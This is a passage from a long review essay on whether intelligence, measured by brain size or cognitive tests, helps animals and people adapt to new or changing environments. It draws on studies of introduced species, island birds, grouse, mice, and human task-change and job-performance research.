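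Species with larger brains had moved into the city more successfully, and so had species whose members varied a lot in their fear of cars. The average level of fear made little difference. Among the 21 species with data on both brains and fear, brain size no longer predicted success once the researchers accounted for variation in fear. The best explanation of the data was that individuals varied more in species with larger brains, and that this variation helped the species enter the city.

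In earlier work on burrowing owls, Carrete and Tella found that each owl's fear of people changed little over time. A species can therefore move into a city because some of its members are already tame, while the nervous ones stay in the countryside. This would make the species adaptable even if no individual bird changes its behaviour. The later study's sample is small, though, and the effect of variation in fear only just reached statistical significance.

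Johnson-Ulrich and Forss (2025), in *How cognitively demanding is the urban niche?*, argue that city animals won't necessarily outperform their country relatives in tests, although many researchers have expected them to because cities present so many new problems. Flexible behaviour may help a species enter a city, but life there may then be easy. For example, a spotted hyena that used to hunt antelope in a group can eat rubbish alone.

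Hyenas fit this argument. Johnson-Ulrich and colleagues tested hyenas from a native habitat, a changing one and an established urban one. They gave them a box of meat with four doors, each of which opened differently. The hyenas from the native habitat were the most innovative, and the other two populations did not differ from each other. The researchers also mention grey squirrels, which solve problems better than other squirrels and have spread successfully in Europe. Urban and rural grey squirrels performed about equally well, in both their native and introduced ranges, so the species probably had these abilities before it moved into cities or was brought to Europe.

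Experience with people can also distort the results. An urban animal that has raided bins all its life has practice opening plastic containers, so a plastic puzzle box is less new to it than to a rural animal.

*Behavioral flexibility and its drivers in semi-urban vervet monkeys* (Barnes, Robira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice of this kind makes monkeys more flexible. The researchers recorded how often each of 42 monkeys on a residential estate in South Africa entered buildings or investigated bins. They then offered the monkeys a transparent box with a peanut inside, which a monkey could open by lifting the lid or pulling out a drawer. Later, they added locks that the monkeys had to twist open. They measured how readily each monkey switched between methods it knew, found new ones and repeated what had worked.

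Monkeys that spent more time around human structures were no more ready to switch or innovate, and those that were good at either did not eat more human food. Barnes and colleagues conclude that vervets were already flexible enough to exploit the estate. They also found that the three abilities were mostly unrelated, although each could be mistaken for behavioural flexibility. Flexibility may therefore be several separate abilities, even if it helps a species in a new place.

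This is consistent with the introduction studies, since a species may need flexibility to enter a new environment but not to stay there. It also means that living in an unusual place is poor evidence of intelligence, because the place may be easier to live in than it looks.

### What does brain size measure?

The studies of introduced species found an effect of relative brain size, but absolute size may be a better guide to intelligence. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared primates on several cognitive tests and found that absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size corrected for body size. For mammals, however, Sol and colleagues found that absolute brain mass had no effect on establishment success. This contrast makes it harder to treat relative brain size as a measure of intelligence, although it may arise because one study covered only primates and the other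 covered a wide variety of mammals.

Neuron counts may be a better measure than brain size. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, which may explain how a crow with a walnut-sized brain can compete with monkeys on some tasks. Sol and another team later estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and found that birds with more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain most involved in learning and decisions, were more innovative. Birds whose brains were large, either in absolute terms or relative to body size, had more pallial neurons. Relative brain size may therefore be a reasonable rough guide for birds, but nobody has counted neurons in enough introduced species to repeat the worldwide tests using neuron counts.

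Susan Healy and Candy Rowe made a broader criticism in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2007). Different brain regions do different jobs, so a species could have a large brain because it sees well, moves skilfully or remembers thousands of hiding places. Researchers have linked overall brain size to so many kinds of behaviour that we learn little from one more correlation about what the extra tissue is for. Sol and colleagues reply that the large parts of the brain tend to grow together and that flexible behaviour probably depends on several of them. This is a fair reason to study whole brains when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that any extra success comes from thinking rather than from seeing or moving.

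In *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses of cognitive evolution* (2022), Rebecca Hooper, Becky Brett and Alex Thornton tested how reliable such comparisons are. They compared brain and body measurements for more than 1,000 bird species across several datasets and found that the datasets disagreed substantially. They then analysed crows and their relatives repeatedly, changing the data source, the variables and the classification of each species' behaviour. Different reasonable choices could support contradictory conclusions about why large brains evolved.

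Hooper's team was studying why brains evolved and did not reanalyse the introductions, where the outcome is more clear-cut. The mammal measurements also seem fairly consistent. Among species with data from several sources, about 93% of the variation in relative brain size was between species and 7% was within them. But researchers still have to decide which species to include, how to adjust for ancestry and which other traits to control for. The evidence would be much stronger if independent teams had repeated the worldwide tests with different data and analyses chosen in advance.

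### Did large brains come before or after the move?

If large-brained animals live in variable or unfamiliar places, their brains may have helped them settle there, or life there may have favoured larger brains. Researchers can separate these explanations by studying birds on remote islands, where a few birds arrive and their descendants evolve for many generations.

In *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018) compared 110 bird species found only on oceanic islands with 1,821 other bird species. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even compared with their closest mainland relatives. Shrinking bodies, which would also make brains relatively larger, did not explain the difference.

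They then used the family tree of birds to estimate the brain sizes of ancestral species. Ancestors that went on to colonise islands did not have noticeably larger brains than those that stayed on the mainland. Common colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as large-brained crows and parrots. But the colonists' descendants had larger brains than their mainland ancestors, so most of the increase probably happened after the colonists arrived.

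Unpredictable food may have caused island birds to evolve larger brains. Sayol and colleagues used 15 years of satellite measurements to show that plant growth varied more from year to year on islands than on the mainland. Unlike mainland birds, island birds often can't fly elsewhere in a bad year. In the Galápagos, for example, woodpecker finches use tools more when drought drives insects from the leaves into crevices. Island birds also take longer to develop, which gives a large brain time to grow. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the ancestors' brain sizes from living birds rather than fossils. Their estimate of the increase was also only just distinguishable from zero.

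This supports the claim that changing conditions can favour larger brains, but it also shows that birds did not need a large brain to reach an island and survive there. Someone who knew only that island birds have large brains could have wrongly concluded that large brains had made them good colonists. The human record could be misread in the same way. Timmermann and colleagues suggested that migration forced early humans to acquire new skills. If so, the demands of living across a wide range may have helped to produce human intelligence.

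The introduction studies are less vulnerable to this objection. Most of the releases happened within the past few centuries, and a species' success in New Zealand cannot explain the brain size it already had in Europe. Some other trait could still cause both large brains and success, since large-brained animals also tend to live longer. How the animals travelled may also matter. Birds that colonise an island by themselves have to cross the sea, which depends on flight and luck, while people carried the introduced birds across.

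### Do animals have general intelligence?

Even if larger brains help introduced animals by making them better learners, the advantage might come from a narrow skill, such as finding food, rather than general intelligence. To tell the difference, researchers need to know whether animals that are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others.

Burkart and colleagues concluded in their review that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They cautioned that a statistical factor isn't enough to show general intelligence, and that researchers still had to check whether the factor reflects reasoning and learning across many kinds of task. Benjamin Ashton and colleagues gave wild Australian magpies four cognitive tasks and found that birds that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Females with higher overall scores also raised more young.

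Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found much weaker support in 2020, when they combined 555 correlations between cognitive measures in nonhuman animals. The average correlation was 0.185, so an animal's score on one task accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

A weak correlation like this can still produce an impressive general factor if an experiment includes only a few tasks. Suppose there are *k* tasks, and every pair has the same correlation, *r*. The largest component in a standard analysis then accounts for this share of the variation:

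(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If five tasks have a correlation of 0.185 with one another, the largest component explains 35% of the variation, not far below the 40% typical of human *g*. But it would explain 20% even if the tasks were completely unrelated, because the largest component always accounts for at least one task's worth of variation. With twenty tasks and the same correlation, it explains 23%. A five-task mouse experiment that finds a factor explaining 35% of the variation is therefore weaker evidence for general intelligence than the comparison with humans suggests.

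Weak correlations could also reflect poor tests. If a hungry monkey tries harder on Monday than on Tuesday, its scores will differ even if its ability hasn't changed. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, recommend tasks that suit each animal's way of life. Ferrets, for example, don't use their paws to handle objects in complicated ways, so a puzzle that requires this could make them seem less intelligent than they are.

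Most of these correlations concern differences within a species (*g*), but the introduction studies compare species, so the relevant factor is *G*. Deaner's work on primates gives some support for *G*, but nobody has given a similar range of tests to the deer, finches and geckos released around the world. It would help to know whether a species' score on *G* predicts establishment success better than a narrower measure, such as how often it tries new food.

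Current evidence suggests that birds and mammals with relatively large brains do modestly better in new environments. The evidence is weaker for amphibians and reptiles, and in mammals the number of animals released matters more than brain size. In birds, a willingness to find food in new ways probably explains part of the advantage. A species could have that willingness without being unusually capable in other ways, so studies of animals introduced to new places do not yet show that general intelligence makes animals more adaptable.

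## How do species with small brains come to live in so many places?

House mice live on every continent except Antarctica, although a mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram. People carried them most of the way in ships and sacks of grain, but some populations now live without people. Sealers accidentally brought mice to Marion Island, in the sub-Antarctic, in the early nineteenth century. Their descendants eat mostly insects and seeds, and sometimes attack albatross chicks. E. M. O. Laurie reported in 1946 that mice can even breed in cold stores at about −10 °C.

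The house mouse, like the Virginia opossum, lives in more kinds of places than the chimpanzee does. It manages this mainly by eating almost anything, building warm nests and breeding fast. A female can have her first litter at about two months old, after a three-week pregnancy. Mice also learn, but hardly anyone would explain their range by their ability to reason.

### Travelling well

Human trade has carried the Argentine ant from South America to every other continent except Antarctica. Its colonies have many queens, and a queen can start a new nest by leaving on foot with some of the workers, so a few ants in a plant pot may be enough to begin an invasion. Outside heated buildings, however, the ant lives mostly where winters are mild and the soil is moist, so it has reached many countries without having to cope with many climates.

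The globe skimmer, a dragonfly, spreads without human help. It crosses the Indian Ocean on seasonal winds and lays its eggs in rain pools, where the young can be ready to fly in about six weeks. It breeds in warm regions around the world but looks for much the same conditions in each. Because it can leave when a place dries up, it has less need to adapt to drought.

Animals that live near people may also succeed partly because they were already common nearby. Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015), in *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, compared the birds at 93 sites in Oslo with those at 188 forest and farmland sites around it. Species that were common outside the city were usually common inside it, and breeding habitat and nest site also mattered. Regardless of its intelligence, a bird that nests in large numbers in the surrounding woods has many chances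 to settle in a city park.

These routes sometimes overlap with intelligence. *Behavioral convergence under urbanization* (Mikula, Blumstein and Tryjanowski, 2026) reports that house mice whose ancestors have lived beside humans longest are better at getting food out of puzzles than mice with a shorter history. Living with people may have favoured mice that solve problems. A broad diet can also go with a larger brain, and *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* found this link among birds with generalist habits. It suggests that generalists meet unfamiliar conditions more often, which would favour flexible behaviour.

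### One species or thousands?

Ants as a group live in deserts, rainforests and cities because they have split into many specialized species, more than 14,000 of which are known. Saharan silver ants look for food on sand hot enough to kill most insects, while the leafcutter ants of the American tropics grow fungus on chopped leaves, and neither could live the way the other does.

The difference is even greater among microbes, which have no brains. As a group, they live in polar ice, in boiling springs and deep underground. But one species, *Pyrolobus fumarii*, found at vents on the Atlantic seabed, grows only between about 90 and 113 °C. Comparing humans with microbes means comparing one species with a vast number of them.

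Some individual microbe species are versatile too. *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, forms spores that survive heat and drought and start growing again when conditions improve. Microbes also reproduce quickly, which lets them adapt genetically faster than any large animal can. In ideal conditions, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* divides about every 20 minutes. If an antibiotic killed all but one resistant cell, that cell could have a billion descendants in ten hours at that rate.

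Human populations specialise too, but mostly through knowledge passed down through generations, and they remain one species. A family can move from one specialism to another if somebody teaches them, which a silver ant can't do. Counting habitats misses this unusual feature of the human range.

### Two kinds of bird in the cold

Ants and mice have small brains in absolute terms, but the cognitive buffer hypothesis is about brain size relative to body size. A fairer test is whether animals with relatively small brains can live where conditions change a lot. Grouse have some of the smallest brains for their body size of any birds, yet they stay all year in northern forests and on Arctic tundra.

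Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, asked whether birds like grouse are exceptions. They studied 1,280 species that do not migrate and divided the world into six kinds of region, from warm and stable to cold, seasonal and unpredictable. In most regions, the species' relative brain sizes clustered around the middle of the range. In the coldest and most variable regions, species fell into two groups, one with small brains and a larger group with large brains, with almost no species in between.

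To check whether this could be chance, Fristoe and Botero drew 10,000 random sets of the same number of species from the worldwide list. The random sets very rarely resembled the real northern birds. They then looked at 623 migratory species and found no such gap among those that breed in the north. Migrants leave before winter, so winter probably keeps out resident birds with medium-sized brains.

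The large-brained residents get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of finding it. The small-brained ones have other traits in common:

- **Diet:** nearly all of them can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow. These foods are so fibrous that a bird needs a large gut to digest them.
- **Reproduction:** they lay many eggs a year. Small-brained birds that breed slowly are common in the tropics, but they disappear towards the Arctic.
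- **Body size:** they are large. A big bird can store more fat and loses heat more slowly, and it has room for the gut.

Few birds have the energy for both a large gut and a large brain. In *Big brains or big guts* (2019), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, Fristoe adds that small-brained birds with large guts reproduce quickly enough to recover after a winter that kills many of them. Large-brained birds mostly can't, because they spend longer raising fewer young.

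This would also explain the gap. A bird with a medium-sized brain may not be clever enough to find good food in winter, but its brain already uses too much energy for it to maintain a big gut or lay large clutches. Fristoe and Botero present this as a possible explanation and did not measure death rates to test it.

The random draws did not adjust for ancestry, and grouse may have inherited the whole combination from one ancestor. The figures on reproduction covered only 272 species. The apparent limit that a large brain places on eating fibrous plants was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a simpler estimate of relative brain size. None of this changes the basic observation that grouse live through Arctic winters. But their success is in surviving change, and a bird that can survive on willow buds in the tundra might do badly in a rainforest.

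### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, according to Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. In an experiment they describe, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and the large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring. Because the researchers chose which fish to breed, this result is better evidence that large brains have drawbacks than a comparison of different species would be.

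When a cold-blooded animal's body temperature is low, its brain uses a larger share of its energy, because the rest of the body slows down more than the brain does. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, compared more than 1,000 species and found that those with larger brains tended to have warmer bodies and larger newborns. A young animal has to grow its brain and body at the same time, and growing a big brain is easier if its parents supply more energy early on.

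A large brain also takes time to become useful. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that many young mammals can recognise and handle ordinary foods around weaning, but learn to dig out hidden food or use tools much later. Until then they need feeding or protection, which delays their own breeding and their mother's next birth.

*Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* reports that warm-blooded animals tend to have smaller brains where they regularly go hungry, as on some small islands. This conflicts with Sayol and colleagues' finding that island birds have larger brains, so hardship seems to increase brain size in some cases and reduce it in others. It may favour larger brains where animals can find more food by thinking, and smaller ones where there is no more food to find.

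Within a species, too, a group can have smaller brains without being noticeably less flexible. Gorshkova, Kyomen and colleagues (2024), in *Food quality influences behavioural flexibility and cognition in wild house mice*, kept descendants of wild mice for several generations on either ordinary or richer food. The mice on ordinary food had smaller brains for their body size. In later generations, mice on the two diets did about equally well at reversal learning. Those on ordinary food were better at opening puzzle boxes, probably because they wanted the reward more. Gorshkova and colleagues measured brains and reversal learning in different mice, so they can't say whether individuals with smaller brains learned worse.

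### When is learning worth the cost?

A simple calculation shows how physical tolerance can make learning unnecessary. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't describe any real species.

Suppose an animal with a fixed way of life earns 1 in seasons that suit it and a smaller amount, *b*, in seasons that do not. If the chance of a suitable season is *p*, it earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average. A learner adjusts to every season but pays a cost, *c*, for its brain, so it always earns 1 − *c*. The learner does better only if

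*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The first bracket is how often the fixed animal is in trouble, and the second is how much trouble it is in.

| Chance of a suitable season (*p*) | Fixed animal's earnings in a bad season (*b*) | Fixed animal's average | Learning pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

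In the first two rows, conditions are bad half the time. An animal that suffers badly in those seasons would gain from a brain that cost up to 0.40, while one that is barely affected by them would gain only if the brain cost less than 0.05. A grouse that can eat pine needles is more like the second animal, so a variable climate does little to favor a bigger brain in it.

However, if the numbers are the share of a population that survives each season, they should be multiplied, not averaged. With *b* = 0.2, one good and one bad season leave a fifth of the fixed population, the same as losing 55% in each. Learning is now worthwhile even if it lowers survival by up to about 0.55 per season. With *b* = 0.9, the limit is still about 0.05. Learning is therefore most valuable to animals that a bad season would nearly wipe out.

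The calculation also assumes that tolerance has no drawbacks. If the fixed animal loses 0.1 in every season because of its large gut, the limit in the second row rises from 0.05 to 0.15. And the calculation assumes the learner always finds the right answer, which Franklin's men did not. Real animals can also combine some learning with some tolerance, as mice do.

### Steadier numbers, slower recovery

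Large brains do seem to help birds through variable conditions. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) estimated how much the populations of 126 North American land bird species rose and fell between years, using counts that volunteers make along the same roads every year. Populations of species with small brains for their body size fluctuated more in more variable environments, while those of large-brained species were about equally stable across environments.

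Brain size was one of several influences, and the whole statistical model explained only 22% of the differences between species. Migratory species were also steady in all environments, presumably because they are away during the worst part of the year.

Fristoe and colleagues then used the family tree of 1,288 resident species to work out whether large brains or variable habitats came first. Large brains were about as likely to evolve in stable places as in variable ones, but large-brained lineages were more likely to move into variable places, or to stay when their habitat became variable. Sayol and colleagues inferred the opposite order for island birds. Both orders can happen, since brains that evolved for one reason may later be useful for another.

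In mammals, a large brain can be a disadvantage. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 474 mammal species and their status on the Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct links from indirect ones. Species with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species with these traits were at greater risk. The analysis found no direct link between brain size and risk except in primates, where larger brains were directly linked to higher risk.

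The bird and mammal results can both be true because the two studies measured different things. The bird study removed long-term trends before it measured fluctuations, so a species that declined smoothly towards extinction would count as steady. A large brain may help animals survive a bad winter without helping them replace those that die.

Suppose a large-brained species can grow by at most 5% a year and loses 10% of its members in a harsh winter, while a small-brained one can grow by 40% and loses half. The large-brained species has steadier numbers. Now suppose hunters kill 10% of both species every year. Even without harsh winters, the large-brained species shrinks by 5.5% a year and loses over 40% of its members in a decade, while the small-brained one can still grow by 26% a year. These numbers are invented, but Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that slow reproduction went with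 higher extinction risk among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. They found no such link among 40 species threatened only by habitat loss, though that sample may be too small to show one.

The drawbacks of a large brain may also be smaller for birds. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite earlier work that found no extra extinction risk in large-brained birds, and suggest that a large brain slows reproduction less when more than one adult feeds the chicks.

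Large-brained mammals breed slowly, but among primates, more of the young survive to breed in species with larger brains. Song and van Schaik (2025) found this in *Slowly but Surely*, using records of 18 species in places without hunting. They think the likely cause is better protection and feeding by parents, although long-lived, slow-breeding mothers might keep more young alive whatever their brain size. Hunters who kill adults would remove this advantage, because young primates often die if they lose their mother.

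However, human hunting has not always been worse for large-brained animals. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when people were spreading across the world and the climate was changing quickly. The survivors had brains 53% larger for their body size when the researchers allowed for differences between the major groups of mammals, but only 14% larger when they accounted for the full family tree. Many of the small-brained species that died out, such as giant ground sloths and the giant relatives of wombats, lived in South America or Australia, where extinctions were especially severe, so they may have died out partly because of where they lived.

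Among carnivores, the effect of brain size on extinction risk may have reversed. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's finding that, over 40 million years, carnivores with larger brains were less likely to go extinct, except among the biggest species. In living mammals, he found that larger brains are associated with a higher risk. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also links larger brains to higher risk, although a small geographic range was the best predictor in that study. The change may have happened because modern guns and farming kill or displace animals faster than slow breeders can recover, however well they learn to avoid people.

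Humans avoid part of this problem because mothers get so much help. Without that help, a species with human intelligence might cope well with each new danger and still recover too slowly to spread.

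## Do more intelligent people adapt better to change, and does personality matter?

Biologists usually have to infer an animal's intelligence from its brain size, but psychologists can test people's intelligence and then watch how the same people cope when conditions change. These studies mostly concern how quickly and how successfully people adapt, because they follow people through one change rather than many environments. The studies can also show whether other traits, such as calmness or ambition, help people cope.

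### Changing the rules without warning

In a task-change design, people learn a task, and then its rules change without anyone telling them. For example, a trainee might learn to judge loan applications mainly by the applicant's income. Halfway through the session, savings begin to matter more than income, and she has to notice that her decisions have started to go wrong and work out why.

An experimenter can measure how well she did before the change, how far her score fell immediately afterwards, and how quickly it rose again. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose Anna and Ben each complete twelve trials, and the rules change after the sixth:

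| | Trial 1 | Trial 6 | Trial 7 (new rules) | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's score | 50 | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Ben's score | 40 | 50 | 45 | 60 |

If both improve steadily between these points, Anna is ahead on every trial. But she loses 15 points when the rules change, while Ben loses 5. Anna is more adaptable if adaptability means doing well under the new rules, but Ben is if it means losing little when the rules change. If it means recovering quickly, they are equal, at 3 points a trial.

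Even the recovery depends on how a researcher measures it. One common method, the discontinuous growth model, fits this equation to each person's scores:

score = *a* + *b* × (trials so far) + *c* × (1 after the change, 0 before) + *d* × (trials since the change)

Here *c* compares the first score under the new rules with the score the person would have reached if the old trend had continued. Anna had been gaining 4 points a trial and would have reached 74, so she fell 19 short. Ben had been gaining 2 points a trial and would have reached 52, so he fell 7 short. The value of *d* is the new rate of improvement minus the old one, which is −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben. Anna now seems to recover worse than Ben, although both gain 3 points a trial under the new rules.

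If the researcher stops the "trials so far" count at the change, *c* becomes the plain drop of 15 or 5 points and *d* becomes 3 for both. Paul Bliese and Jonas Lang explained in 2016 how such choices alter what the model tests. Both versions are valid, but a finding that intelligent people "recover more slowly" could mean only that they had been learning unusually fast before the change.

A large drop may also just show that someone scored well before the change. If each problem has four possible answers, a person who never learned the old rules scores about 25% by guessing, both before and after the change. A person who had mastered the old rules might fall from 95% to 25%, but it would be odd to call the guesser more adaptable.

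### What happened when the rules changed

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000) had 73 undergraduates make decisions on 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for deciding correctly changed after problem 25 and again after problem 50. Before the first change, students with higher cognitive ability made better decisions, and personality made no detectable difference. Afterwards, the advantage of higher ability grew.

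Two personality traits also began to matter once the rules changed. Students who were more open to experience, meaning curious and receptive to new ideas, did better. Conscientious students unexpectedly did worse. The researchers traced this disadvantage to being orderly, dutiful and deliberate, not to self-discipline or striving for achievement. Dutiful people may have been slower to abandon rules they had learned to follow, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

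However, sticking to the rules is a disadvantage only if the rules have changed. For example, a dutiful cook who prepares bitter manioc the usual way is safer than a curious one who experiments with the method.

The experiment was also small. With 73 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation between about 0.08 and 0.50. But a later experiment with 73 teams found a similar pattern. *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (LePine, 2003) reports that after an unforeseen change, teams did better if their members had higher cognitive ability, more drive to achieve, more openness and less dependability. None of these traits explained which teams did well before the change. The better teams seem to have coped partly by reorganising who did what, which an individual working alone cannot do.

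In his 2007 doctoral dissertation, Lang used a tank-battle simulation called TankSoar to separate the immediate drop in performance after a task changes from the later recovery. He and Bliese published the study in 2009 as *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*. Each of the 184 participants completed twelve trials, and the task changed after the sixth. Performance dropped more among people with higher general mental ability, and there was no evidence that they relearned the task any faster or more slowly than others.

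This result need not contradict the student experiment, in which ability mattered more after the change. LePine and colleagues measured how strongly ability predicted people's decisions in each phase, while Lang and Bliese measured how much each person's performance fell and recovered. A more able person can lose more than a less able one and still perform better. The tasks also differed, and a task that lets able people build a large lead before the change gives them more to lose.

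Together, the two experiments suggest that more intelligent people often perform better after conditions change, but not that change disrupts them less. For survival, the level of performance after the change may matter more than the size of the drop. If Anna and Ben both needed 50 points to stay alive, Anna would survive the change and Ben would not, even though he lost less. But if each had committed all their earnings before the change, Anna's larger loss could ruin her first.

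In 2020 Lukasz Stasielowicz combined 133 correlations between cognitive ability and adaptation, from 47 independent samples. On average, people with higher cognitive ability adapted better, but the relationship was modest. The studies differed in their tasks, in whether the participants were students or employees, and in whether adaptation was measured by an objective score, another person's rating or a self-rating. People who rate themselves as adaptable may not do best under new rules, so an average across these measures is only a rough guide.

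### Does ability predict how well people do their jobs?

Far more research relates test scores to job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined studies from this century covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16.

The true correlation is probably higher, because job performance is hard to measure. Two supervisors may disagree about the same worker, and random errors in their ratings weaken any correlation with ability. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, for example, a correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.21. Sackett and colleagues got 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings and, in some of the studies, for restricted range.

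This is much lower than the 0.51 that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998, which became the standard estimate. In 2022 Sackett and another team reanalysed twentieth-century research and put the correlation at 0.31. The table converts each figure into the chance that someone with above-average ability is also an above-average performer, assuming ability and performance both follow a bell curve. If ability made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

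| Estimate | Correlation | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| This century, uncorrected | 0.16 | 55% |
| This century, corrected | 0.22 | 57% |
| Twentieth century, 2022 reanalysis | 0.31 | 60% |
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |

Much of the dispute concerns range restriction. If a firm hires only people of high ability, its employees will differ little in ability, and any remaining differences in their work will mostly have other causes. A researcher who studies only these employees will underestimate how much ability matters among everyone who applied. The usual correction is

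corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is how many times wider the spread of ability is among applicants. If *r* is 0.22 and *u* is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.32. If *u* is 1, the correction changes nothing.

Sackett's team argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had corrected too much for a narrow range of test scores. Many studies test people who already have the job, and their employers rarely used the same test to hire them. The team therefore saw little reason to assume that these employees' scores varied much less than applicants' scores.

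Kulikowski replied in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for ability even if they never use a test. They ask for qualifications and hold interviews, both of which are related to ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their level of ability. He also objected to how the team compared its 2022 estimate with Schmidt and Hunter's older figure. The older figure was for jobs of medium complexity, while the 2022 estimate combined jobs of all kinds. Ability matters more in complex jobs, so a different mix of jobs could change the average.

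Kulikowski gives good reasons to think the range is somewhat restricted, but he doesn't show by how much, and the size of the correction depends on that. How much his objection matters also depends on the question. An employer wants to know how applicants for one job will do, but anyone asking whether intelligence helps people in general should consider the whole population, in which ability varies more than among the accountants or drivers at one firm.

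### Why a good worker may not be an adaptable one

Even a correlation of 0.51 would be only indirect evidence that intelligence makes people adaptable, because a worker can do the same job well for twenty years without facing much change. Kulikowski says that more able people acquire job knowledge faster and in greater amounts, which suggests that ability may help mainly while a worker is learning the job. If so, it should help again whenever the job changes, but a supervisor's overall rating does not separate performance during those changes from performance at other times.

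An employee's success also depends partly on the training, tools and colleagues that a workplace provides, which would be missing in an unfamiliar habitat. *Dynamic performance* (Walkowiak, 2020) describes a case in which such support failed. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The air traffic controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which management tolerated although the rules forbade it. Because of maintenance, he was using a backup radar system that lacked a visual collision warning, and he also had to deal with a delayed flight. The instructions for the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. A more intelligent controller might have noticed the danger sooner, but better staffing or a working alarm might also have prevented the crash.

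Walkowiak distinguishes adaptability, a characteristic of a person, from adaptive performance, which is what the person does when things change. Elaine Pulakos and colleagues divided adaptive performance into eight kinds, including learning new procedures, handling emergencies, working with people from other cultures and putting up with physical conditions such as noise. General intelligence plausibly helps more with learning a procedure than with enduring noise.

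Standard ability tests are also poor measures of some cognitive skills that help with new problems. The National Research Council's *Adaptability and Inventiveness* (2015) describes a test that asks people to list the consequences of strange events, such as nobody needing to eat. Researchers gave 1,819 US Army officers twelve minutes to complete five such problems. The scores predicted the officers' rank and other career outcomes even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and leadership expertise, and explained a further 20% of the variation in the typical outcome.

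This surprisingly large improvement suggests that producing ideas is partly separate from choosing the right answer on a test. But the ability measure covered only verbal reasoning, and the researchers combined several ways of scoring the same answers, which may have made the new test look more useful than it is. Rank also depends on many things other than coping with change.

### Calm and ambition

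In *Personality and Adaptive Performance at Work*, Huang, Ryan and colleagues (2014) looked specifically at adaptation, combining 71 independent samples that totaled 7,535 people. They chose three traits that might have helped our ancestors in unfamiliar places: emotional stability (the tendency to stay calm and recover from setbacks), ambition (a part of extraversion), and openness (the trait that helped the students in the rule-change experiment).

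Emotionally stable and ambitious people adapted better at work. Ambition best predicted proactive adaptation, such as changing how a team works before it has to, while emotional stability best predicted how people reacted to changes they hadn't caused. Both traits had stronger effects among managers than other employees, perhaps because managers have more freedom to act on their inclinations.

Openness did not help predict adaptive performance at all. This is surprising because Stanek and Ones report in *How Cognitive Abilities Relate to Personality Traits* that more intelligent people tend to be more open. If intelligence helps people adapt at work, open people should have had at least a slight advantage for that reason alone. Curiosity may help someone discover new rules in a simulation but do little for them in an office, where a manager usually announces the new procedure and the hard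 part is carrying it out.

The overlap between ability and personality also makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Stanek and Ones find that general mental ability correlates with combinations of traits that involve emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. A calm person may do well in an emergency because she is calm, because she is clever, or both, and a study that measures only one of these traits cannot show which.

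The correlations for personality can't be fairly compared with the 0.22 for ability, because Huang and colleagues studied adaptive performance and Sackett and colleagues studied overall job performance, in different sets of people. The experiment by LePine and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because the same students took all the tests and did the same task. Only ability predicted performance while the rules stayed the same, but personality added to the prediction once they changed.

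### Living in another country

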